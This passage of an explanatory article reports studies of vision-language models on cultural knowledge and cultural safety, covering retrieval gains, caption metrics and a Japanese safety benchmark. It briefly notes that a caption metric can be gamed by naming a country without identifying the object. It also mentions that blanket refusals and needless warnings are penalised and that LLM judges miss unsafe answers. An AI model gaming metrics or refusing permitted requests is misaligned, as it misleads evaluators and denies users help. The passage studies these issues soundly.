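Retrieval raised accuracy by 6.2 points on average, but three models account for most of that, and the other 14 gained about 2 points on average. The largest gains may not come entirely from added cultural knowledge. Without retrieval, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 10 points below the 3-billion-parameter version, which suggests that some models had trouble with the question format. Still, relevant articles helped more than unrelated articles or random strings of letters, so the content did matter.

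GPT-4.1 gained nothing from the articles, perhaps because its training had already covered most of their content. LLaVA-OneVision lost 12.5 points, so developers can't assume that extra text is harmless. The first 256 tokens of the best article usually worked at least as well as whole articles.

All the retrieved text was in English, so when it helped, the missing knowledge was available in English and the model had failed to learn or use it. This suggests that correcting cultural errors does not always require text in other languages, at least for subjects that English Wikipedia covers. Li and colleagues warn that relying on Wikipedia favours cultures with a larger presence online, and they suggest using collections curated by museums, libraries and archives. Even with retrieval, most models did much worse on questions about Nigeria and Indonesia than on those about the other countries.

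Retrieval can also repeat a mistake in recognition. If the program that chooses the articles mistakes the erhu for a violin, it will supply an article about violins, and the model will have a written source for the wrong answer. Retrieval is more likely to help when a model lacks background knowledge than when its encoder confuses two instruments.

Li and colleagues also tested captions and found that retrieval raised the average score from 57.5% to 68.8%. A caption gets full credit on this measure if it contains the name of the right country or a word such as "Chinese". The measure matched human judgements better than four standard measures did, but "a Chinese woman with an instrument" would score 100% and "a woman playing an erhu" would score zero. Training a model to do well on this measure would encourage it to mention the country whether or not it had identified the object.

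### Cultural safety

Some errors would remain even if a model recognized everything in a picture. ChatGPT removed a hijab that it had recognized, so training it on more captions of hijabs would probably not have prevented this. The remedy for that fault is alignment, or training a model to behave as people intend. *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (2025) proposes a way to test whether models respond safely in cultural situations and strategies for aligning them.

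This kind of alignment still depends on cultural knowledge. GPT-5.2 got fewer than half of the NORMVIZ pairs right even from written descriptions, so training it to give more warnings could easily produce incorrect warnings.

Testers therefore need to know whether an unsafe answer came from misreading the picture or from poor judgement. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) score the two separately. They translated 320 cases from an existing safety test into Japanese, had the translations edited, and added 82 pictures adapted to Japanese culture. Translation alone would have kept the original pictures, as translating LLaVA's captions did. Their five-point scale also rewards useful answers, so a model can't get top marks by refusing everything.

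Noe and colleagues found large differences in safety among five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They also tested two language models as judges, which agreed with people more often when given a reference answer but still missed many unsafe responses. Developers who use such judges to choose training examples for alignment could reward some of the answers they want to prevent.
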